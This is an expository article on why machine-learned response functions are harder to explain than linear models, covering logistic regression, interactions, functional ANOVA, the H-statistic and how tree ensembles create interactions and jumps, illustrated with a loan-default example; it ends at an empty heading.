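# Why machine-learned response functions are hard to explain: interactions, non-monotonic behaviour and the comparison with linear models

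## Linear models, learned models and what an explanation must say

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown from recorded facts, called inputs. For example, a bank uses an applicant's debts and payment history to estimate the chance that she will default on a loan, and a hospital uses a newborn's vital signs to estimate the chance that the baby will develop sepsis. An algorithm fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes, a process called training. The resulting rule, which maps input values to a prediction, is the model's response function.

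For decades, banks and insurers usually used linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. Machine-learning methods such as tree ensembles and neural networks put far fewer limits on the shape of the response function. They often predict better, but people find their predictions harder to explain. Secrecy is only a small part of the problem, because a bank could inspect every parameter of its own neural network and still not know what to tell a refused applicant.

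### Reading a logistic regression

A plain weighted sum suits a yes/no outcome badly, because it can fall below zero or rise above one, and a probability cannot. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for such outcomes, gets round this by working with odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, can take any value, and that is the quantity the model adds up. Take a small invented example:

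z = −2 + 1.0A + 0.8B + 0.5C

Here z is the log-odds of default, so the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A stands for high card utilisation (the applicant uses most of her credit limit), B for a short credit history and C for a recent credit enquiry. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not.

An applicant with none of the three flags has z = −2, a default probability of about 12%. High utilisation always adds 1.0 to z, whoever the applicant is. Adding 1.0 to a logarithm multiplies the thing underneath it by e, so high utilisation multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. A short history multiplies them by about 2.2 and a recent enquiry by about 1.6. The effect of A on the probability, however, is not constant:

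| Other flags | Probability without A | Probability with A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| C only | 18.2% | 37.8% | 19.5 points |
| B only | 23.1% | 45.0% | 21.9 points |
| B and C | 33.2% | 57.4% | 24.3 points |

The model is the same in every row. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest at 50%, so the same step of 1.0 in log-odds raises the probability more for an applicant who starts closer to 50%.

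The same coefficient in a logistic model can change one person's classification but not another's. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice has a predicted risk of 10%, Bob has one of 25%, and anyone at 50% or above counts as high-risk. Both learn that an input has a coefficient of 1.61, which means that one more unit of it multiplies their odds by 5. That increase would raise Alice's risk to about 36% and Bob's to 62.5%, so only Bob would become high-risk, although both received the same explanation.

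The same researchers tested how well specialists read coefficients by surveying AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each respondent saw small two-input models with their coefficients and a starting prediction, and had to work out in which direction, and roughly how far, the prediction would move when one input changed. Respondents had little trouble with direction. On size, the most common response for the logistic models was "don't know", followed by a wrong answer, and few respondents got it right. When the researchers replaced the S-shaped curve with straight segments, so that a coefficient translated directly into probability, most answers on size were correct; the 95% confidence interval for the gap in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points. The result is weakened somewhat because nobody had told the respondents that they were looking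 at a logistic regression, so they had no particular reason to use the formula. Still, the most familiar "transparent" model clearly needs some translation, and it would be wrong to compare machine learning with an imagined model that needs none.

Inputs can also be numerical measurements. In the *Logistic Regression* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar fits a model that predicts the sex of Chinstrap penguins from body measurements. The coefficient for bill length is −0.53, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds that the bird is female by 0.59 if the other measurements stay the same. The constant term is usually less useful. Here it describes a penguin whose bill and flippers have zero length, which is impossible, whereas the −2 in the loan model describes a real kind of applicant.

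### Trees, forests, boosting and neural networks

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no tests. The first test might separate applicants whose card utilisation is above 80% from the rest, and the next test on each branch can use a different input. Every applicant ends up in one final group, or leaf, and the prediction is the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf.

Single trees are often not very accurate, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains hundreds or thousands of trees, each on a random sample of the cases and with random subsets of the inputs available to it, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. Each new tree, usually small, corrects part of the error left by the earlier trees, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. For a yes/no outcome, that sum is normally on the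 log-odds scale, as in logistic regression.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and training adjusts the weights. Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, another chapter of his book, that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow.

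In *Annexe 2*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, grades common model types by how easily people can interpret them. Linear regression gets a high grade, and logistic regression a good one, slightly lower because of the logistic transformation. A single decision tree also gets a high grade if it is small. Random forests and neural networks get very low grades. Although a forest consists only of trees, there may be thousands of them, some with hundreds of tests each, and the prediction is an average over all of them, so following any one tree explains very little.

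### Explaining a model and explaining a prediction

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all the cases it handles, for example that default risk rises with card utilisation. A local explanation covers one case or a small group of similar cases, for example why a particular applicant got 57%.

In the loan model, the same coefficients provide both the global and the local explanations. For an applicant with all three flags, the sum starts at −2, utilisation adds 1.0, the short history adds 0.8 and the enquiry adds 0.5, which gives 0.3, or 57%. These three added numbers are attributions, the amounts that each input contributes to a single prediction. Utilisation has the largest attribution for every applicant who has that flag. Anyone who knows the global explanation can work out the local ones without consulting the model again.

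In a tree ensemble or a neural network, an input may matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another, so a global statement about its effect has to be an average or an approximation. Analysts mostly explain such models after training, with separate methods that test how the predictions respond to changed inputs. Molnar contrasts this with models that are interpretable by design, though he regards the distinction as blurred. Even a logistic regression needs some processing after training before anyone can read its effects as odds or probabilities.

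How much an explanation has to contain depends on who wants it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability among regulators. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles call for giving the people affected by a decision easy-to-understand information about how the system reached it. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority describes it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. An explanation that meets the US definition could easily fail to meet the other two.

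The American wording also allows an answer that is correct but nearly useless. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the UK public sector, notes that every model is transparent in a formal sense. Even a network with a hundred million parameters is a closed set of computable steps that could all be listed. Such a list would not show what role each part plays in the outcome. Someone who wants to contest a refusal, or to check a model before a bank uses it, needs to know which way an input moves the prediction, by how much, and whether those answers would be the same for a different applicant. In a linear model, the input's coefficient answers all three questions, at least on the log-odds scale.

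### The scheme of Hall, Ambati and Phan

How much of that information remains available depends on the shape of the response function. *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Ambati and Phan, 2017) sorts response functions by shape and notes what a user can say about each.

Linear, monotonic functions are the easiest to explain. A function is monotonic in an input if the prediction changes in only one direction as that input rises. In Leslie's example of a job selection based on an exam, a monotonic model never chooses a candidate over an otherwise identical one with a higher score. If the function is also linear, the prediction changes at a constant rate, given by the input's coefficient. A lender can then generate reason codes (stated principal reasons for a refusal) automatically and rank the inputs by importance.

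A nonlinear, monotonic function changes in only one direction as an input increases, but at a varying rate. For example, each further missed payment might raise the predicted risk, the first by a lot and the sixth by very little. No single coefficient describes this effect, but more missed payments still mean higher predicted risk for everyone, so lenders can usually still give reason codes. Lenders can make machine-learned functions monotonic by adding constraints during training. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of gradient boosting for credit default, reports that software for these constraints is widely available but that there is little evidence on how much they reduce performance.

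Most machine-learning algorithms produce nonlinear, non-monotonic functions unless they are constrained. The prediction can rise and then fall as an input increases, and at varying rates. Hall and colleagues write that the only standard measure for these functions is usually relative variable importance, which ranks inputs by how strongly they affect the predictions. This ranking rarely shows even the average direction of an effect. A lender who knows only that "account age" ranks second cannot tell an applicant whether her account is too new or too old.

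The article also mentions, in brackets, linear, non-monotonic functions. The term refers to methods that join several straight segments at bends, since a single straight line cannot reverse direction. The article sets these aside as less accurate than fully nonlinear functions and less interpretable than monotonic ones.

Hall and Gill (2019), in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, restated the scheme as a scale of high, medium and low interpretability, and described the wider taxonomy around it as heuristic and practical. Nonlinear, monotonic functions, rated "highly interpretable" in 2017, were now "fairly interpretable" and sat in the middle of the scale, probably alongside the functions made of straight segments.

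The scheme is useful but has two gaps. The class of a logistic regression depends on the scale, because the model is linear in the log-odds but follows an S-shaped curve in probabilities, which makes it nonlinear and monotonic. The bigger gap is that the scheme leaves out interactions, where one input's effect depends on the value of another. The three classes describe what happens as one input changes, so a function that rises steadily in every input counts as monotonic even if the size of each rise depends on all the other inputs. Leslie addresses this with a separate condition that a readable model should have few inputs and few interactions. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) likewise lists additivity, the absence of interactions, as a property distinct from linearity and monotonicity.

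### Two differences, as a thesis

The 2017 article discusses interactions in its advice to readers whose linear model performs much worse than a machine-learning model. It names two of the main differences between the approaches. Machine-learning algorithms build "many implicit, high-degree variable interactions" into their predictions, and they create response functions that are nonlinear, non-polynomial, non-monotonic and even non-continuous.

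"High-degree" means, in their usage, that more than two or three inputs act in combination, and "implicit" means that nobody wrote the combination into the model. In a logistic regression, the analyst has to add an interaction as an extra term with its own coefficient. The loan model above has no such term, and would need one if high utilisation were more dangerous for applicants with a short history. A tree ensemble or a neural network can learn interactions during training without such terms. A non-polynomial function cannot be written as a finite sum of powers and products of the inputs. A non-continuous function jumps, so a tiny change in an input can produce a sudden change in the prediction.

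A model can have interactions without non-monotonic behaviour, or the reverse. A model that adds up one curve per input has no interactions, yet each curve can bend and change direction as often as needed to fit the data. A model with many interactions can still be monotonic in every input. Both properties are tendencies of learned models, and they depend on settings as much as on the type of algorithm. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* that boosted trees with a single test each produce a nearly additive model, although boosted trees are generally considered opaque.

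Hall and colleagues wrote for practitioners. Their article surveys techniques with illustrative plots, and Hall worked at H2O.ai, a company that sells machine-learning software. They do not measure how many interactions a trained model contains, how strong those interactions are, or how much of any accuracy advantage comes from them. The last question matters in practice because they suggest adding interactions to the linear model to close the gap. If a few added terms are enough, the many high-degree interactions in the machine-learning model contribute little that a lender would miss; otherwise, some of the accuracy comes from the part of the response function that is hardest to explain.

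## What an interaction is and how many a model can hold

To find out how much of a model's accuracy comes from interactions, an analyst must be able to recognise and measure them. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) define an interaction as a failure of additivity, meaning that the separate effects of two inputs do not add up to their combined effect. They find the word somewhat unfortunate because it suggests that two things act on each other in the world, as two drugs might, which the statistical definition does not imply.

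### The difference of differences

For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the check needs four predictions. Take the effect of switching A on when B is 1, and subtract the effect of switching A on when B is 0:

[f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

The first number in each pair of brackets is the value of A and the second is the value of B. If the result is zero, A and B do not interact. In the additive loan model, A adds 1.0 to the log-odds whatever B is, so the result is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. Swapping the roles of A and B gives the same answer, so an interaction is a property of the pair and not of either input alone. For numerical inputs, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses the same idea with slopes. Two inputs interact if the slope of the model's output with respect to one changes with the value of the other.

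A third-order interaction between A, B and C is the difference of differences for A and B among cases with C = 1, minus the same quantity among cases with C = 0. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the general rule, which is a sum over all on/off combinations of the inputs, with a sign that flips each time one more input is off. "Off" can mean any baseline value, such as the average income, so the rule is not limited to yes/no inputs. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) states the same condition another way. A set of inputs has a joint interaction if no sum of functions, each leaving out at least one of those inputs, can reproduce their combined effect.

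Any set of two or more inputs can form an interaction. A model with n inputs has 2^n subsets of inputs, and removing the empty set and the n single inputs leaves 2^n − n − 1 possible interactions. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,555 possible interactions in total.

Mathematically, a model could contain every possible interaction among its inputs. Twenty 0/1 inputs have 1,048,576 combinations of values, and a function that assigns an arbitrary prediction to each combination can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products, with one coefficient for each set of inputs. Such a model would be equivalent to a list of about a million predictions. No ordinary data set could determine it, since 10,000 past loans would cover less than 1% of the combinations. For the rest, the prediction depends on how the training algorithm generalises from the loans in the data.

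Searching a finished model for interactions also takes a lot of computation. Friedman notes that the number of averages needed to isolate a single interaction grows exponentially with its order. His method rewrites the response function as sums and products of one-input functions, which makes the averages much faster to compute. Even so, with about 20 inputs, he considers a complete search generally feasible only up to about order four, which covers 6,175 of the million or so possible interactions.

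### A model with a three-way interaction

Two extra terms turn the loan model into one with interactions:

z = −2 + 1.0A + 0.8B + 0.5C + 1.2AB − 2.5ABC

As before, A is high card utilisation, B a short credit history and C a recent credit enquiry. The product AB is 1 only for applicants with both of those flags, and ABC is 1 only for applicants with all three. The model has eight possible predictions:

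| Other flags | z without A | z with A | Effect of A on z | Probability without A | Probability with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| C only | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 18.2% | 37.8% |
| B only | −1.2 | +1.0 | +2.2 | 23.1% | 73.1% |
| B and C | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 33.2% | 26.9% |

High utilisation adds 1.0 for applicants with a long history, whether or not they have a recent enquiry. It adds 2.2 for those with a short history and no recent enquiry, but slightly lowers the predicted risk for those with both a short history and a recent enquiry. The three-way term alone causes this reversal. Without it, high utilisation would add 2.2 for this last group too.

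Someone who looked only at single inputs and pairs would get this wrong, because the coefficients of A and AB are both positive. Friedman warns that when a higher-order interaction is present, the form of a lower-order one depends on the values of other inputs. Here the difference of differences for A and B is +1.2 among applicants without a recent enquiry and −1.3 among those with one. The analyst therefore has to decide how to average over enquiries before reporting a single interaction between utilisation and credit history.

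### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a standard way to do that averaging. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the underlying decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, meaning inputs whose values carry no information about each other. The decomposition splits a response function into a constant, a main effect for each input, a part for each pair of inputs, a part for each triple and so on. Each part must average to zero over any one of its own inputs, which keeps main effects out of the pair parts and pair effects out of the triples.

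*Additive Decomposition*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, computes the parts in order, starting with the constant. The constant is the average prediction. The main effect of A is the average prediction at a given value of A, minus the constant. The AB part is the average prediction at given values of A and B, minus the constant and both main effects. Higher-order parts follow the same pattern, each subtracting all the lower-order parts for its features.

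Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is 1 for half of all applicants. The average of z is then −0.8625. Among applicants with high utilisation (A = 1), the average is −0.375, so the main effect of A is +0.4875 for them and −0.4875 for everyone else. Among applicants with both A and B, z is 1.0 or −1.0 depending on C, and averages zero. Subtracting the overall average (−0.8625) and the main effects of A (0.4875) and B (0.3875) from that zero leaves an AB part of only −0.0125.

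With independent inputs, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of z, so each part has a clear share:

| Part | Coefficient in the formula | Pure effect when all its inputs are 1 | Share of the variance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.49 | 34.7% |
| B | 0.8 | +0.39 | 21.9% |
| C | 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.6% |
| AB | 1.2 | −0.01 | 0.02% |
| AC | none | −0.31 | 14.3% |
| BC | none | −0.31 | 14.3% |
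| ABC | −2.5 | −0.31 | 14.3% |

Main effects account for 57% of the variance, pairs for 29% and the triple for 14%. The table's coefficients and pure effects differ greatly, although they describe the same model. AB has a large positive coefficient but almost no pure effect. AC and BC have coefficients of zero, yet each accounts for as much variance as the triple. C, a recent enquiry, has a positive coefficient but a negative pure effect, because it adds 0.5 in three of the four combinations of A and B and subtracts 2.0 in the fourth.

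### Why coefficients and pure effects differ

The coefficient 1.2 is the difference of differences for A and B when C is 0. The pure effect of AB comes from averaging the difference of differences over all applicants. It is +1.2 for half of them and −1.3 for the other half, so the average is close to zero. The pure effects of AC and BC are found the same way. A and C do not interact when B is 0, but their difference of differences is −2.5 when B is 1, so they do interact on average.

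Coefficients also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. If an analyst replaces C with D, "no recent enquiry", the same model becomes

z = −1.5 + 1.0A + 0.8B − 0.5D − 1.3AB + 2.5ABD

Every applicant gets the same prediction as before, but the coefficient of AB has changed from +1.2 to −1.3. *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) makes the same point about numerical inputs. Subtracting a constant from an input can change which coefficients are zero and which are positive, so a non-zero coefficient is a poor definition of an important effect in a model with interaction terms.

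*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the operations AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is) can contain the same interaction except for its sign, although they look like two different kinds. This happens when the inputs are equally likely. Each operation then consists of main effects plus a checkerboard pattern, which has one value where the inputs agree and the opposite value where they differ.

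Their remedy, purification, moves effects out of the interaction table until only the checkerboard is left. For AND, the table has the rows 0, 0 and 0, 1. The second row averages 0.5, so the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from it and adds 0.5 to the first input's main effect. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and the algorithm moves those amounts to the second input's main effect. The table then contains +0.25 where the inputs agree and −0.25 where they differ. Every row and column averages zero, and the predictions are unchanged. In larger models, the algorithm starts with the highest-order tables and works down, producing the functional ANOVA decomposition.

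Purification can have a large effect on real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error. They also reinterpreted a 2016 study by Wright and colleagues, which had suggested that random forests are bad at learning interactions. The study simulated data from several formulas. After purification, the interactions in these formulas were all equally strong, but the main effects were three times as strong in one formula as in another. On this reading, the forests were better at finding interactions between inputs that also had strong main effects.

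A drawback of purification is that the answer depends on the population. If only 10% of applicants had a recent enquiry, the average difference of differences for A and B would be +0.95 instead of −0.05, with no change to the model. When Lengerich and colleagues imitated COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the population they assumed. They recommend using the true distribution of the data, which analysts seldom know. A coefficient avoids this dependence because it describes one fixed reference group. The coefficient of 1.2 is exactly right for applicants without a recent enquiry, and it is the more useful number for a lender explaining a decision to one of them.

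### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are rarely independent. For example, applicants who have used up their credit limits probably also make more enquiries. When inputs are dependent, the step-by-step subtraction no longer gives a valid decomposition, and analysts need weaker conditions. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) traces these conditions to work by Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007. Each part must still be uncorrelated with the parts built from a subset of its inputs, so the AB part contains nothing that A or B could explain alone. But the main effects of A and B may now be correlated with each other, as may the AB and AC parts. The variance shares then add up to 100% only with extra terms for these overlaps.

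The decomposition remains unique as long as every combination of values can occur. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where some combinations cannot. Suppose a lender's data contain no applicant with both high utilisation and a short history. Three combinations of A and B remain, and a constant and two main effects can reproduce any three predictions exactly, so an interaction term would be redundant. The model will still produce a number for the first applicant with both traits, but the past data cannot show whether that number should include an interaction. If two inputs are always equal, even the main effects become arbitrary, because crediting either input gives the same predictions. Ferrere and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by preferring lower-order parts, and note that it comes from the data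 and affects every method of this kind.

When inputs are correlated, a model can also contain interactions that the real relationship does not have. If risk is a curved function of utilisation, a training algorithm can approximate the curve with utilisation alone or by combining utilisation with a closely related input. Friedman and Popescu call the interactions created by such combinations spurious, and note that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial ones. An interaction in a model is therefore weak evidence that it exists in the world, at least when the inputs involved are strongly correlated.

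Ferrere and colleagues also measured how much of the output of some trained models could be reproduced by main effects alone. For a data set on mushrooms, main effects reproduced practically all of it. They explained 45% of the variance in the output of a random forest trained on positions in the game Connect-4, 36% for a deep neural network trained on matches of the video game Dota 2, and 0.3% for a neural network that classified poker hands. The poker result makes sense, since a single card gives almost no information about whether a hand contains a pair or a straight. These results confirm that trained models can consist largely of interactions, but they are weak evidence about credit models, because three of the four data sets come from games in which combinations matter by design.

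### The H-statistic

A full decomposition is often more than an analyst needs. Friedman and Popescu proposed a simpler measure, now known as the H-statistic, that requires only the ability to run the model. It uses partial dependence: set an input to a chosen value for every case in the data, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions. Doing this for one input gives a function F_j, and doing it for two inputs together gives F_jk. After shifting each function so that it averages zero, the statistic is

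H²_jk = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

The sums run over the cases in the data. If the two inputs do not interact, F_jk equals F_j + F_k and the statistic is zero. Otherwise it gives the fraction of the pair's joint variation that the sum of the two separate functions does not account for. Similar formulas test whether one input interacts with any of the others, or whether three inputs interact beyond their pairwise interactions.

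In the three-input example, with the same independent and equally likely inputs, H² is 0.0004 for AB, 0.29 for AC and 0.39 for BC. The pure effects of AC and BC are equally strong. Their scores differ only because B has a weaker main effect than A, which makes the joint variation in the denominator smaller for BC. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model when the aim is to find influential interactions, and both pairs then score 0.14.

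Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, show how serious the denominator problem can be. They simulated 1,000 cases with ten inputs, five of which had no influence on the outcome, and trained a random forest. The standard H-statistic indicated the one true interaction, but also many strong interactions among the five irrelevant inputs, whose joint variation was close to zero. Removing the denominator eliminated most of these false interactions. However, even the version without a denominator showed a moderate interaction between two additive inputs when they were strongly correlated (about 0.92). Partial dependence is a likely cause, because it averages predictions over combinations of values that hardly ever occur, where the model had little data to learn from.

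*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that there is also no agreed value at which an interaction counts as strong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, Friedman and Popescu generate artificial data sets from a model without interactions, retrain the full model on each, and see how large H becomes. This comparison is sound, but it requires training the model many times. The H-statistic is best used to decide which pairs to examine more closely.

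### Dependence on scale

All the numbers for the example so far are in log-odds, and they would be different on another scale. The additive loan model has no product term in its formula, but it still has interactions in probability. High utilisation adds 15 percentage points for an applicant with no other flags and 24 points for one with both other flags.

Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, show that an interaction in probability can also have the opposite sign to the coefficient of the product term. They cite a review which found that none of 72 economics articles using product terms in nonlinear models interpreted the coefficient correctly. They advise calculating the difference of differences in probabilities directly.

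Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* that whether that is the right quantity depends on the question. He separates "mechanical" interactions, which come from the S-shaped curve, from "conceptual" ones, in which one input really changes the influence of another. Imagine a school that texts parents when a pupil misses homework. If the school wants to know how many more pupils will get an A, the mechanical part matters, because pupils who were going to get an A anyway cannot improve. If it wants to know whether the texts make pupils more involved, and grades are only a proxy for that, the coefficient is the better guide. For a lender that sets interest rates from default probabilities, the mechanical part matters.

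There is no neutral scale for deciding whether an interaction is present. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives an example in which three of four groups have success rates of 60%, 30% and 80%. "No interaction" would mean a rate in the fourth group of 50% if effects add up in probability, 40% if they multiply, and about 53% if they add up in log-odds. With enough data, a result that counts as no interaction under one model is a statistically significant interaction under another.

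The choice of scale can affect policy. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos exposure multiplied it by 10.2, and both together multiplied it by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the combined figure would be about 221, so the two interact strongly and negatively on the multiplicative scale. If the extra risks added up, the figure would be 30.9, and the difference from 43.1 was not statistically significant. The study was meant to determine whether asbestos-exposed smokers needed special help to quit. The additive scale was the relevant one for that question, and the result on that scale suggested that they did not, because smoking added about the same absolute risk for them as for others.

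Differences in scale also complicate comparisons between models. Gradient boosting normally works in log-odds and a random forest in probabilities, so a relationship that is additive in one may require interactions in the other. Analysts who report the number or strength of a model's interactions should also report the scale.

Reversals of direction are the exception, because stretching or compressing a scale cannot turn an increase into a decrease. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, so a reversal is never removable. They cite a large British study of one type of hormone-replacement therapy, in which users had a higher risk of endometrial cancer than non-users if they were of normal weight and a lower risk if they were obese. In the loan example, the jump from +1.0 to +2.2 among applicants without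 a recent enquiry would disappear on a suitably compressed scale. But for applicants with a short history and a recent enquiry, high utilisation has an effect of −0.3, which lowers the predicted probability of default from 33% to 27%, and it would lower the prediction on any other scale that keeps riskier applicants above safer ones.

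## How tree ensembles produce interactions and sudden jumps

A decision tree can learn the three-way interaction in the loan model without anyone writing a product term. If the tree tests utilisation, then credit history, then recent enquiries, it has eight leaves, one for each combination of A, B and C. Those leaves can hold the model's eight predictions exactly, including the reversal for applicants with a short history and a recent enquiry.

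### Paths as products

A smaller tree shows where the product terms come from. It tests utilisation, and tests credit history only if utilisation is high. It adds −0.2 to the log-odds of an applicant with low utilisation, 0.1 if utilisation is high and the history is long, and 0.7 if utilisation is high and the history is short. As a formula, each leaf is its value multiplied by the conditions on its path:

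−0.2(1 − A) + 0.1A(1 − B) + 0.7AB

Every applicant meets all the conditions of exactly one leaf, so the other two terms are zero. Multiplying out gives

−0.2 + 0.3A + 0.6AB

which contains the product term AB.

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, write a whole ensemble this way, as a sum over the leaves of all its trees. For a numerical input, the condition is an interval. If a path tests whether utilisation is above 40% and later whether it is below 80%, the two tests merge into one condition, so testing the same input again does not raise the order of the interaction. A path that tests d different inputs gives a product of d conditions and can produce an interaction of order d.

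A tree that splits on two inputs in a row does not always produce an interaction between them. Suppose the tree tests credit history on both branches, and a short history adds 0.6 on each. The leaves still contain products of A and B, but these cancel when the leaves are added up, so the two effects are additive. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, point out that a tree can split on two inputs in a row purely because of their main effects. Counting the inputs on each path therefore gives an upper limit, often a loose one, on the interactions in a model.

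### Depth limits the order, the number of trees does not

A tree with a single split uses a single input. Grouping a sum of such trees by input gives one function per input, with no interactions. Those functions can still be complicated. For example, 50 trees that split on utilisation at different thresholds add up to a step function with 50 jumps, each of which may go up or down. *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024) describes how tree depth captures interactions between inputs, while boosting captures the curved response to each input.

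Adding trees adds terms to the sum but never multiplies one tree's terms by another's. Even ten thousand trees of depth 2 therefore contain no three-way interaction and cannot reproduce the loan model. In any sum of such trees, the difference of differences for A and B is the same with and without a recent enquiry, whereas in the loan model it is +1.2 in one case and −1.3 in the other. This limit applies on the scale on which the trees are added, normally log-odds for a boosted yes/no model.

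A tree of depth 6 has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so 500 such trees have up to 32,000, compared with at most 400 for 100 trees of depth 2. Each prediction from the 500 trees is the sum of one leaf value per tree, and each value can depend on up to six inputs. Six is the default maximum depth in XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, so users who keep the default allow interactions among up to six inputs.

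Many of the interactions in a trained ensemble are trivial. Yang and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with ten inputs, of which five affected the outcome and only two interacted. XGBoost models of depth 2 contained interactions between nearly all of the 45 possible pairs of inputs. A pruning procedure removed all but the five real main effects and the one real interaction, and the predictions on test data improved. The other interactions had come from noise in the training data.

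### Deep forests and shallow boosted trees

Random forests usually consist of deep trees. A deep tree fits the noise in its training sample as well as the pattern, and averaging many trees cancels much of this noise. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the trees share, so each tree must be deep enough to capture the pattern by itself. Boosting can start with shallow trees because later trees correct the errors of earlier ones. Because its trees are deeper, a forest can represent interactions of much higher order. A tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024 leaves, each of which can depend on up to ten inputs.

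A forest can represent interactions but may fail to find them. The training algorithm adds one test at a time, each time choosing the test that most reduces the error at that step. If two inputs matter only in combination, testing either one alone brings no immediate gain, so the algorithm may never test either. This fits Lengerich and colleagues' finding that forests do better on interactions between inputs with strong main effects.

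Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, compared forests, XGBoost and neural networks on data simulated from 12 formulas, with 50,000 or 500,000 cases. The forests generally predicted worst for numerical outcomes, but were only slightly worse for yes/no outcomes. In several instances they missed true interactions and detected others that were not in the formula. The researchers suspect that the trees chosen during tuning were not deep enough, so the results may somewhat understate how well forests with fully grown trees perform.

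### Jumps and flat stretches

A tree gives the same output to every case in a leaf, so its response to a numerical input is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. Suppose a tree splits on income at 40,000 and predicts a default risk of 30% below that threshold and 20% at or above it. The predicted risk is then 30% for an applicant who earns 39,999, but 20% for one who earns 40,000 or 60,000. The threshold may have no economic meaning, since the algorithm typically places it halfway between two values in the data.

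Averaging makes the jumps smaller. If 100 of the 500 trees in a forest contain this drop of 10 percentage points and all 100 split at exactly 40,000, the forest's prediction falls by 2 points there. If their thresholds are instead spread between 35,000 and 45,000, the prediction falls by the same 2 points in 100 steps of 0.02 points, and a plot of the curve looks almost smooth. Boosting adds the trees' outputs instead of averaging them, but it first multiplies each output by a small number, the learning rate, which also keeps the individual steps small. Larger jumps remain wherever many trees use the same threshold.

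A jump can also be an interaction. If the tree applies the income test only to applicants with high utilisation, only their predictions will change at 40,000. Two people with the same income and the same pay rise can then get different results, and a plot of the average effect of income will show a jump that is too large for one and too small for the other.

Some jumps are real, and trees learn them well. Liu and colleagues found that XGBoost did better than neural networks on formulas with jumps and sharp turns, while the networks did better on smooth ones. Other jumps are noise. On a synthetic credit-approval data set, Yang and colleagues restricted XGBoost to 20 intervals per input and required its predictions to move in only one direction as each of two inputs increased. The curves became visibly less jumpy, and performance on test data did not change.

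Averaging across trees can pull extreme predictions toward the middle. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, tree ensembles, especially forests, tended to make high predictions too low and low predictions too high. A forest predicts a probability near zero only if nearly all its trees do, because a few higher values pull the average up. In one simulation the forest flattened a U-shaped effect, and increasing the sample from 50,000 to 500,000 cases did not solve the problem.

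A tree ensemble's response is flat beyond the range of the training data. If the highest income threshold in any tree is 180,000, applicants who earn 200,000 and 2 million get the same prediction, provided their other inputs are equal. A logistic regression would instead continue with the same slope. No training data supports either extrapolation. The flat response usually gives less extreme predictions, but it also stops the prediction from changing with an input once that input's values are unfamiliar.

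### Reading the interactions back out

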